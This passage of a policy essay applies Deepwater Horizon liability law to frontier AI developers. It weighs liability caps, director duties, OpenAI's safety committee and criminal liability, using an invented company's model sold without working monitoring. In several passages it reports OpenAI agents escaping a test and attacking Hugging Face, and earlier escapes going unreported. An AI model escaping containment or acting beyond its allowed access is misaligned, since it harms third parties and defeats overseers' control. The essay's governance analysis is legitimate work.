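The act makes a "responsible party" strictly liable for removing spilled oil and for several kinds of damage. For an offshore well, the responsible party is the company that holds the lease or permit for the area. It must pay for harm to property and natural resources and for lost income, so a beach hotel can claim for cancelled bookings even if no oil touches the building. Deaths and injuries fall under other laws.

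The company pays all removal costs, but section 2704 of the U.S. Code's *Navigation and Navigable Waters* title caps its liability for damages. The cap was $75 million in 2010. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (2014) raised it to $133.65 million, and its latest adjustment (2023) brought it to about $167.8 million. These increases only reflected inflation. After the Deepwater Horizon spill, some senators tried to raise the cap to $10 billion, but Congress did not pass their bill.

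A company loses the liability cap if gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a violation of a federal safety, construction or operating regulation was a proximate cause of the spill, meaning a cause close enough for the law to count. This applies whether the misconduct was the company's or a contractor's. The company also loses the cap if it fails to report a spill it knows about or should know about, or refuses reasonable requests to help with the clean-up.

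An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a well could cause $2 billion in damage, and following a safety rule costs $6 million a year but cuts the yearly chance of a spill from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. The rule prevents expected damage of

$2 billion × (1/100 − 1/200) = $10 million a year

so it is worth following. But if the company's liability could never exceed $168 million, following the rule would save it only $840,000 a year, ignoring clean-up costs, and it would do better to break the rule. If the cap falls whenever a violation causes the spill, following the rule saves the company the full $10 million.

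### The pressure test on the Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, the rig was about 50 miles off Louisiana, finishing a well called Macondo. BP was in charge of the well, Transocean owned the rig and employed its crew, and Halliburton had supplied the cement meant to seal the well. Heavy drilling mud was holding back the oil and gas, and the crew was about to replace it with lighter seawater. First they had to check that the seal would hold without the mud.

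They lowered the pressure in the well and watched for signs that oil or gas was pushing in. One pipe showed no flow for 30 minutes, but another showed a pressure of 1,400 pounds per square inch, which meant the well was not sealed. But BP's two supervisors on the rig declared the test a success, and Transocean's crew agreed. They blamed the reading on a "bladder effect". No witness at the later trial had ever heard of this effect as a reason to pass such a test. When one of the supervisors, Robert Kaluza, explained the theory in an email five days later, BP's vice president for drilling in the Gulf replied with more than 500 question marks.

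About an hour after the test, the other supervisor, Donald Vidrine, called Mark Hafle, a senior BP engineer in Houston. Hafle told him that a properly arranged test could not show pressure on one pipe and none on the other. But Hafle did not check the well's data, which he could see on his computer, and neither man ordered a new test. They still had 36 minutes before oil and gas rose past the blowout preventer, the valves on the seabed that can close a well in an emergency. Vidrine told the crew to keep pumping out the mud. The explosions and fire killed 11 men, and oil flowed into the Gulf for 87 days.

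### How the court divided the fault

Judge Carl Barbier of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana tried the case without a jury. In his *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law, Phase One Trial* (2014), he held that BP had been grossly negligent. He defined gross negligence as an extreme departure from the care that the circumstances required. BP argued that it meant recklessness, which is harder to prove, but Barbier found that Vidrine and Hafle had also been reckless.

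He reasoned that a more dangerous activity requires more care. Macondo was a deep, high-pressure well where BP had already had trouble, the test had a simple pass-or-fail result, and repeating it would have cost very little. A court could apply the same reasoning to a developer that had publicly rated its own model Critical.

| Company | Share of fault | Degree of fault | Main failures |
|---|---|---|---|
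| BP | 67% | Reckless | Misread the test, ignored Hafle's observation, took risks to save money |
| Transocean | 30% | Negligent | Misread the test, reacted too late, maintained the blowout preventer badly |
| Halliburton | 3% | Negligent | Missed a warning in the well's data |

Halliburton's small share shows how much the allocation of fault depended on causation. Barbier called its conduct over the cement "egregious" because the mixture was unstable and the company had destroyed computer simulations after the accident. But he concluded that the cement had failed because it was in the wrong place, not because it was unstable, so he assigned Halliburton no fault for the mixture. The percentages also don't show who finally paid, because Barbier enforced BP's contractual promises to cover some claims against both contractors.

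Barbier thought BP deserved punitive damages as well. Precedent in his region allowed them only if the recklessness came from company policy or involved an official with the authority to make policy, and Vidrine and Hafle were too junior. He criticized this rule, writing of the person who judges a pressure test that "who that person is should have little legal significance". The federal pollution penalty had no such requirement, so BP was liable for its employees' gross negligence whatever their rank.

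### Which violations should remove the cap

BP had already given up its cap, so Barbier did not need to decide whether the company had lost it. He returned to the question anyway because he thought he had made a mistake in 2012, when the government tried to remove the cap for BP and Anadarko, a part-owner of the well.

The government had relied on a rule requiring a company's casing and cementing to prevent fluids from escaping through the well into the sea. In 2012 Barbier refused to let a violation of this rule remove the cap, because he considered it equivalent to a ban on oil spills. In 2014 he reversed himself, saying he now understood much better how important cementing was. He found that the failed cementing was a proximate cause of the disaster.

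His first view has considerable merit. Oil can hardly escape through a well whose casing and cement have done what this rule requires, so almost any blowout would break the rule and remove the cap, even for a company that had taken every reasonable precaution. Barbier also found that BP had violated a rule to work in a "safe and workmanlike manner". That rule has the opposite problem, because a judge must first decide what was safe, much as in a negligence case.

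### The Clean Water Act penalty

The Clean Water Act adds a civil penalty for every barrel spilled, which the owner or operator of a well can owe even without being at fault. For this spill, the maximum was $1,100 a barrel, rising to $4,300 if gross negligence or wilful misconduct caused the discharge.

Nobody had measured the flow, and the experts disagreed widely. In the court's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law, Phase Two Trial* (2015), Barbier decided that 4 million barrels had left the reservoir. He subtracted the 810,000 that ships had collected before they touched the sea, which left 3.19 million. The maximum for gross negligence was therefore

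3.19 million × $4,300 ≈ $13.7 billion

and without gross negligence it would have been

3.19 million × $1,100 ≈ $3.5 billion

| Whose estimate | Barrels | Maximum at $1,100 | Maximum at $4,300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP | 2.45 million | $2.7 billion | $10.5 billion |
| Court | 3.19 million | $3.5 billion | $13.7 billion |
| US government | 4.19 million | $4.6 billion | $18.0 billion |

The degree of fault affected the maximum penalty more than the dispute over the size of the spill did. The government's estimate of the oil spilled was 71% higher than BP's, but the finding of gross negligence nearly quadrupled the maximum. BP also argued that regulators had no authority to adjust the original limit of $3,000 per barrel for inflation. Accepting that argument would have cut the maximum by about $4 billion, but Barbier rejected it in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's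 *Order [As to the Maximum CWA Per-Barrel Civil Penalty]* (2015).

A court can impose less than the maximum after considering factors such as the seriousness of the spill, the company's culpability, its efforts to limit the damage and other penalties for the same incident. BP settled in October 2015, before Barbier set an amount, agreeing to a $5.5 billion penalty. That was 40% of the maximum, but about $2 billion more than BP could have owed without the finding of gross negligence.

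Anadarko owned a quarter of the well but did not operate it, and Barbier had held that it was not negligent. It still faced a maximum penalty of about $3.5 billion, according to *Deepwater Horizon*, the law firm Montgomery McCracken's account of the ruling. EPA's *Deepwater Horizon* page lists Anadarko's actual penalty as $159.5 million, which works out to $50 a barrel, compared with about $1,700 for BP.

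The penalty was only about a quarter of BP's settlement with the federal government, five states and several hundred local bodies. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. and Five Gulf States Reach Historic Settlement with BP* gives the total as $20.8 billion:

| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Clean Water Act penalty | $5.5 billion |
| Damage to natural resources | $8.1 billion |
| Damage to natural resources discovered later | Up to $0.7 billion |
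| Economic losses of the five states | $4.9 billion |
| Economic losses of local governments | Up to $1 billion |
| Other claims | $0.6 billion |

The $8.1 billion for natural resources alone was 108 times the 2010 cap. BP had also set aside or spent more than $42 billion on clean-up, compensation and fines by January 2015, according to Scientific American's *BP's Fine for Gulf of Mexico Spill Capped by Ruling*. Barbier found BP's parent company, BP p.l.c., not liable under maritime law, but the parent guaranteed the payments to the federal government. That guarantee made a subsidiary's bankruptcy much less likely to leave the government unpaid.

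### Whom prosecutors charged

BP pleaded guilty to manslaughter and other crimes and agreed to pay $4 billion. Insurance Journal (2016) reported that prosecutors charged only four employees, none of them in BP's onshore chain of command for the well, and that none of the four went to jail.

| Person | Position | Main accusation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Vidrine | Rig supervisor | Manslaughter and pollution | Guilty plea to a pollution misdemeanour; 10 months' probation, 100 hours of community service and $50,000 in restitution |
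| Robert Kaluza | Rig supervisor | Manslaughter and pollution | Acquitted of the pollution charge in 2016 |
| Kurt Mix | Engineer | Deleting text messages after the spill | Conviction overturned; guilty plea to a lesser charge and six months' probation |
| David Rainey | Former head of exploration in the Gulf | Understating the size of the spill | Acquitted in 2015 |

None of the manslaughter charges against the two supervisors reached a jury. An appeals court held that one of the manslaughter laws covered people who ran or navigated a ship, not drilling supervisors. Prosecutors then dropped the remaining manslaughter charges because they thought the case did not meet the criteria for gross negligence, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Former BP rig supervisor found not guilty in oil spill case*. Barbier had found Vidrine reckless 15 months earlier, but the civil case required him only to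 find this more likely than not.

Kaluza's lawyers told the jury that he was off duty when others made the final decisions, and that he did not know several safety devices on the rig were out of order. The jury acquitted him in less than two hours. Hafle never faced charges, although Barbier found him reckless as well. The manager in Houston who had decided to skip a test of the cement never faced charges either.

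As in the Boeing and Davis-Besse cases, prosecutors mostly charged people who had personally handled a test or a message. A director's decisions about budgets or maintenance affect many wells and are much harder to connect to one explosion. Rainey was a senior executive, but he was charged over what he said about the spill afterwards. Shareholders sued BP's directors on the company's behalf, but a Texas judge dismissed the case in 2011 because he thought it should be heard in England.

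The rig supervisors were close enough to the explosion to face manslaughter charges, but too junior for their recklessness to expose BP to punitive damages. The Oil Pollution Act avoids this problem for compensation, because a violation by any employee or contractor, however junior, can remove the company's liability cap. The Act does not make directors personally responsible.

### Adapting the falling cap to AI

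Suppose a similar law made Larkfield, the invented AI company, strictly liable for up to $1 billion of harm from its model Wren. Larkfield would lose the cap if it caused the harm by breaking a federal safety rule. It would owe nothing under this law just for selling Wren without working monitoring in May. After the hospital attack in July, the patients' families could recover up to $1 billion in total without proving fault. To recover more, they would have to prove that Larkfield broke the rule and that this caused the deaths. The law would not need a separate penalty for the breach, because the breach would change how much Larkfield owed for the harm.

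A liability cap of this kind would be fairer to victims than the safe harbour in Illinois SB 3444, under which a developer that met the conditions would owe them nothing. If lawmakers copied the oil law's reporting condition, it would also give developers a strong reason to report incidents, because a developer that hid one would risk unlimited liability for it. The maximum penalty under California's SB 53, by comparison, is $1 million per violation. But the threat of losing the cap would hardly deter a start-up that would go bankrupt well before its liability reached the cap.

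The rule has to be clear, and the developer should not write it, because a developer could protect its cap by promising little. A rule like "Prevent criminal misuse" would repeat the problem with the cementing rule, because every successful crime would break it. "Do not sell a model with hacking tools unless monitoring is running" would be much better, because a court could check Larkfield's records to see whether the monitoring was running and would not have to decide whether Wren had crossed a capability threshold.

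Causation would be harder to prove. Larkfield could argue that the gang would have evaded even working monitoring, just as Halliburton's bad cement turned out not to have caused the blowout. The families would need Larkfield's logs to rebut this, and without working monitoring there might be few. Lawmakers could instead make the developer prove that its violation made no difference. The Oil Pollution Act similarly requires a company that blames a spill entirely on an outsider to prove that it took due care and precautions against what the outsider might foreseeably do. Larkfield could hardly prove that it had taken such care against a gang of hackers if it had sold Wren knowing that the monitoring did not work.

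## Should the directors of AI companies answer for a breach?

Like the Oil Pollution Act, the AI laws in California and the European Union penalise the company rather than its directors. OpenAI's directors nevertheless have unusual safety duties, which the company accepted in October 2025 so that the attorneys general of California and Delaware would let it restructure.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

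OpenAI began as a nonprofit. That nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of the for-profit company that runs the business, according to The Fletcher School at Tufts University. The foundation controls the company through special shares that give it the sole power to appoint the directors. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the terms for California, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists nearly identical ones.

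Under these terms, the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The committee can order safeguards or halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's risk thresholds. The company must also sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. When OpenAI (2024) created the committee, the chief executive was a member and the committee only advised the board.

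These powers are much stronger than the Preparedness Framework suggests. The framework is older than the restructuring and leaves release decisions, including the one on Astra, to the company's leadership. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of critics of the restructuring, says outsiders cannot tell how the two arrangements fit together because OpenAI has not published the contract.

On safety and security issues, the committee's members and the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' profits. A director who votes to delay a model therefore has a good answer for an investor who complains about lost revenue.

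But people can cite the mission to argue for or against a release. A director who thinks careful developers must stay ahead of careless ones could sincerely vote to release a risky model for the good of humanity. Alnoor Ebrahim, a management scholar at Tufts, told Fortune (2026) that it would be hard to hold the two boards accountable for safety, since neither mission explicitly mentions it. The directors also have to recognise when a decision is about safety. When Larkfield, the invented company, opened its model Wren to the public in response to a competitor's strong model, its executives might have called that a sales decision.

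The committee has used its powers. In May 2026 Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman that it had formally requested two model delays and caused others by asking for more information. He said nobody had resisted. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety. Management, rather than the committee, may have made that decision.

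Experts disagreed from the start about how much the arrangement would achieve. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, expected the committee to have a "pretty active role", according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony supports Bartlett's view, at least on releases.

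The committee's oversight of testing and training gives less reason for confidence. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee's part-time members have any dedicated staff, or that anyone told them about earlier escapes before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Tyler Whitmer, who signed the coalition's review, also leads the group suing OpenAI over that attack, so the review is not neutral. But OpenAI could easily settle the questions about staff and earlier escapes by publishing the answers.

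The foundation is also not very independent of the company. Nine of its 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom the foundation appointed to its board and the committee in September 2026.

### Who can enforce the agreements

California's attorney general can take a dispute over the memorandum to the San Francisco Superior Court, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without his consent. The foundation must notify him before it materially changes the committee's authority. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Not For Private Gain notes that Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, has said she is "not shy to go into the courtroom".

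The memorandum gives members of the public no right to enforce it and sets no fines, so California would have to ask a judge for an order. The state could do this before anyone was harmed, for instance if the company released a model over the committee's objection. A dangerous release that the committee had approved would be much harder to challenge, because the state would probably have to prove that the committee's members had considered something other than the mission.

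### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both public benefit corporations. Delaware requires the directors of such a company to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. The board decides how much weight to give each. Anthropic's directors are therefore allowed to weigh profit against safety in a decision where OpenAI's directors are not.

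People harmed by a model cannot sue over how the board struck this balance. Only shareholders who together hold at least 2% of the company can, or, once it is listed on a stock exchange, those with shares worth $2 million if that is less. Not For Private Gain values the foundation's quarter of OpenAI at close to $200 billion, which makes the whole company worth about $800 billion. Before a listing, the shareholders would need

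2% × $800 billion = $16 billion

of shares, which very few investors have. A listing would let thousands of investors bring such a claim. OpenAI may list in 2027, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, and Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) for a public offering in October. They would still probably lose, because Delaware courts must accept almost any informed decision by directors who have no personal interest in it.

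Anthropic's safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic designed it to choose a growing share of the directors, and eventually a majority. It has little say over individual releases, most of which do not need its approval. If the board tolerated a breach, the trust's main power would be to replace the directors it had chosen.

The founders may limit even that power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that they will largely run the company through a special class of shares, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the trust to take control once enough founders have left. Anthropic's trustees are more separate from management than most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors, but they have less power over a release. Anthropic was also never a charity, so no attorney general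 has a similar agreement to enforce against it.

### Applying the duty of oversight to a breach

The directors of both AI companies also owe the duty of oversight that Boeing's shareholders relied on. Coleman, King and Janvier (2026) report in *Operational AI Washing* that no Delaware court had issued a final decision on a board's failure to oversee AI by June 2026. They expect the courts to apply the existing rules unchanged. There is no sign of a final decision since then.

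Suppose Larkfield is a Delaware corporation, and its shareholders sue the directors after the hospital attack. A court would first look for a reporting system. In *Algorithmic Oversight*, Matera recommends that a manager be clearly responsible for the system, that the board get regular reports, and that staff have a reliable way to escalate problems. Larkfield's framework requires a report to the board when a model crosses a threshold, and the board got one in March. That is probably enough to defeat a claim that the board had no system at all.

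The shareholders would do better to argue that the directors ignored a warning. If the chief executive told the directors in May that Wren was going on general sale without working monitoring, that was a very clear warning. If he said nothing, the directors have a decent defence, since a board cannot consciously ignore a problem it has not heard about. The shareholders could reply that the directors knew from the March report that Wren needed monitoring, and knew from the news that anyone could now buy it. Not asking about the monitoring was careless, but a court might not call it bad faith.

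Next, the court would examine what the directors did about the warning. Coleman and colleagues compare two sets of minutes. The first records only that the technology chief gave an update and the board took no action, which would not protect the directors. The second records that directors asked about a backlog in testing, requested written answers within 30 days and scheduled a follow-up. Keeping minutes like the second set is sensible advice, but it also shows how little the duty may require, because a board could do everything recorded there while Wren stayed on sale without monitoring.

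California's SB 53 makes that response much riskier. Before SB 53, Larkfield's directors could have argued, as SolarWinds' directors did successfully, that weak precautions broke no law. Delaware courts do not let directors knowingly allow a company to break the law, even if doing so is profitable. An executive might treat SB 53's maximum penalty as a business expense, because it can be smaller than the cost of a week's delay. If the directors' minutes recorded the same reasoning, shareholders would have excellent evidence of bad faith.

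A vague framework weakens this argument, as OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project over risk tiers suggests. Directors who accept a plausible legal opinion on an ambiguous promise are not knowingly breaking the law, even if a court later rejects the opinion. Matera adds that directors may rely on experts in good faith but should periodically check that doing so is still reasonable.

The shareholders would also have to meet the usual requirements for a derivative suit, including showing a loss to the company. Before the hospital attack, that loss might have been no more than a $1 million penalty, which would barely cover the legal fees. Delaware generally requires shareholders who sue on a company's behalf to have owned shares at the time of the wrong, so people who buy OpenAI shares in a 2027 listing could not sue its directors over the events of July 2026.

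Larkfield's chief executive would face a greater risk of liability than the board. Officers also owe a duty of oversight, and he approved the sale himself. If he knew the monitoring was broken, the shareholders could rely on that knowledge instead of drawing inferences from the questions he failed to ask.

### Possible new duties

Legislators could give directors or executives a more specific duty. Each of the main options has a model in existing law or practice.

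| Duty | Closest model | What it would have required at Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Board approval of each release after a crossing | OpenAI's safety committee | A vote before Wren went on general sale in May |
| Signed certification | Executives' certificates for American companies' accounts | A signed statement in May that the monitoring worked |
| Named responsible executive | Senior managers at British banks | Reasonable steps, by the executive in charge of monitoring, to get it working |
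| Personal duty to report | Directors in the American nuclear industry | A report to a regulator from any director who learned that the monitoring was broken |
| Criminal liability for preventable harm | British law on companies that fail to prevent fraud | Proof, after the July attack, that the company had taken reasonable precautions |

Requiring board approval for releases would make it hard for directors to claim that nobody had told them about one. But a vote on releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened during a test, so the approval would also have to cover dangerous tests and internal use. Part-time directors cannot vote on every experiment, but they could approve the conditions for a whole class of tests and require a new vote if a model escaped.

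Certification has a longer record. Since 2002 the chief executives and finance chiefs of listed American companies have had to certify their financial reports, and those who wilfully certify a false one face up to 20 years in prison. The first chief executive tried under this law, Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, was acquitted in 2005, although five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud. Having to sign still gives executives a reason to check the reports, even though a signature does not prove what they knew. Many now ask their subordinates to sign similar statements first. A certificate that an AI developer's monitoring works would be easier to verify than one about a large company's accounts.

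### Criminal liability for preventable harm

*Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) proposed a new crime in August, after the Hugging Face attack. A human who did what OpenAI's agents did would have committed several crimes. But corporate criminal law depends on finding an employee or manager with a guilty mind, and an AI system is not an employee or a manager.

Under Slabe's proposal, a prosecutor would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a legal threshold, and that the company had developed and deployed the system. Internal use would count as deployment. The company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. He borrows this structure from a 2023 British law. Under that law, a large organisation is guilty if someone acting for it commits fraud for its benefit, unless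 it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

Another legal scholar, Mihailis Diamantis, would instead treat an AI system's conduct as the company's own, as the law does with an employee's. Slabe objects that this ignores the quality of the company's safeguards. Diamantis's approach would also require a court to infer a guilty state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct, which could be difficult to prove.

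Slabe's proposal would work fairly well against Larkfield, which could hardly argue that it was reasonable to sell Wren without the monitoring it had promised. If the company were convicted, a court could go beyond a fine and order it to withdraw the model, or put it on probation with a supervised safety programme. But prosecutors could not act before July, because the crime requires harm. The harm from the Hugging Face attack might not be serious enough to qualify, depending on where legislators set the threshold.

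Slabe writes that a responsible developer "would have little to worry about". This is too optimistic while nobody agrees on which precautions are reasonable for a model like Astra, because a jury would decide that after a disaster. His proposal to make the company prove its case is more convincing, because the company holds the evidence. Britain dropped a similar rule for senior managers before it took effect, partly over human rights concerns, but those concerns are weaker when the defendant is a company, which cannot go to prison.

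The proposal would convict the company, not its directors. For individuals, Slabe points to two US Supreme Court decisions that upheld convictions of senior officers for violations they had not personally committed. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Court held the president of a supermarket chain responsible for a rat-infested warehouse, though he could have defended himself by showing he was powerless to prevent the violation. He was fined $250. American courts have been much more willing to convict without proof of a guilty mind when the punishment is small. Australian laws that Slabe helped introduce are far harsher, with up to 25 years in prison for officers whose negligence causes a workplace death.

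### What a duty on directors could add

A board can act before anyone is hurt. Larkfield's directors could have stopped the sale of Wren in May with one vote, while the hospital's patients had no claim until July. The delays Kolter described suggest that directors will use such a power if they have it and receive the information in time.

A personal duty would also affect people who lose little when the company is fined. An executive who owns 2% of a developer would bear $20,000 of a $1 million penalty under SB 53 and $12 million of a $600 million fine under the EU's AI Act. The $12 million loss is a serious deterrent, but a director with few shares would lose almost nothing even from the larger fine.

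Fines are especially unlikely to lead shareholders to replace the directors, as defenders of corporate fines usually argue they will, at AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Only OpenAI's foundation can appoint or remove directors of its for-profit company, and Anthropic's founders and trust hold much of the power there. Ordinary investors in either company could lose a great deal of money and still be unable to vote the board out.

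The best reason for a personal duty is that it would get information to the board. At OpenAI, responders linked suspicious agent activity to a test on June 27 but advised that stopping the test "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. The attack on Hugging Face came two weeks later. If a director had faced a penalty for failing to report an escape, someone would probably have told the board in June. But too many trivial warnings could obscure the important ones, so the duty should cover a short list of events, such as an escape or a missing safeguard.

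### Expertise and willingness to serve

Many directors know little about AI. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Boards Need to Step Up on AI* cites a 2025 survey in which two-thirds of directors said their boards did not know enough about it, and a 2026 survey in which only 23% called themselves fluent. These surveys mostly covered companies that use AI, and a frontier developer's board should know more. But the two directors who joined both of OpenAI's boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run a digital bank and a custody bank.

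Directors without technical training could not have judged whether Astra met the Critical threshold, but they could have asked whether the monitoring worked, who had tested it and what the testers had failed to break. A law could also require some directors to have relevant expertise, as Boeing's settlement did. It could give the board its own technical staff so that directors would not have to rely on the executives they are supposed to check.

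A harsher law might drive good directors away. In 1985, Delaware's Supreme Court held directors liable for approving the sale of a company after a two-hour meeting. Directors' insurance became expensive and hard to get, and the next year the state's legislature, worried about losing good directors, let companies excuse them from paying damages for carelessness. The worry is greater for an AI developer, because a jury could blame its directors for far more deaths than any ordinary company causes.

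Whether liability deters capable directors depends heavily on its size and scope. Nuclear companies have found directors for half a century despite penalties for those who knowingly conceal a serious defect. Few capable people would refuse a job because they might have to report a danger they knew about, but many more would reasonably refuse if one mistaken vote could bankrupt them. Christiano joined the foundation's board two months after the Hugging Face attack, which suggests that a known safety problem can even attract some experts. He accepted the job under the current, lenient law, however.

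### When insurers pay

Directors rarely pay damages themselves. The law professors Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner found only 13 cases between 1980 and 2005 in which outside directors of American public companies paid out of their own pockets. Insurers usually paid, as they did for Boeing's directors.

This would matter less if insurers made boards more careful, for example by charging a developer more if its board had no independent safety staff. But Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people in the industry for a 2007 study and found that insurers did very little to monitor the companies they covered. Insurers might monitor frontier developers more closely because the potential losses are so large, but it would be unwise to rely on that.

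The fact that insurers pay is a good argument against relying on large damages, but a weaker one against personal duties in general, because legislators can choose penalties that insurance cannot cover. In 2005, 12 former directors of the bankrupt telecoms company WorldCom agreed to pay about $25 million of their own money because the investors suing them insisted on it. Britain forbids firms to insure senior managers against regulators' fines. A ban on serving as a director would also fall on the person responsible rather than on an insurer.

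### Boards that would rather not know

If directors are liable only for what they knew, they may prefer to know less. Executives can help by giving them optimistic summaries, or by discussing bad news with lawyers and leaving it out of the minutes. Delaware's 2025 limits on shareholders' access to company emails strengthen this incentive.

The duty of oversight already discourages complete ignorance, but a board can have a reporting system and still arrange to hear little of importance. The nuclear industry's rules deal with this better because they require companies to have procedures for telling directors about defects. An AI law could similarly require staff to report an escape or a missing safeguard to the board within a day, and penalise the company if they did not. Directors would then have to confirm that they had read the report, which would make it hard for them to claim ignorance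 later, though they might still misjudge the danger.

### Scapegoats

A personal duty could let a company blame one person and change nothing else. Kolter, for instance, would be an obvious target after a disaster, although he does not run OpenAI's research or set its budget. A committee chair who could be held liable for decisions he has little control over might spend more time protecting himself than overseeing safety.

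The present system already has scapegoats, usually junior ones such as Boeing's technical pilot and BP's rig supervisors. A duty on directors would at least move some of the blame towards people with more power. To be fair to directors, the duty should cover only decisions within their control, a limit similar to the defence in *Park*. The company should also remain liable, so that dismissing a director would not save it any money.

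### A narrow duty for directors

On balance, directors should answer for some breaches, but not for every harm their company's models cause. There is a good case for a duty that covers a few specific acts and carries moderate penalties. After a model crossed a safety threshold, the board would have to vote before the company gave more people access to it. Before the vote, the chief executive would sign a statement listing the promised safeguards and whether each one worked. Any director or officer who learned that a safeguard had failed would have to tell a regulator promptly. Lying or staying silent would bring a fine that insurance could not cover, and a ban in serious cases, whether or not anyone was harmed.

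Larkfield's chief executive would have had three choices in May: admit that the monitoring was broken and probably lose the vote, sign a false statement, or open Wren to the public without asking the board. The last two would have been personal violations that a regulator could prove from Larkfield's records, without waiting for a hospital to lose its network.

The directors could still approve the sale after an honest statement, so the regulator would need the power to stop them. Larkfield could also avoid the vote by denying that Wren had crossed a threshold. To limit that problem, the duty should begin as soon as a developer cannot rule out that its model has crossed one, which is when OpenAI imposed its new controls on Astra.
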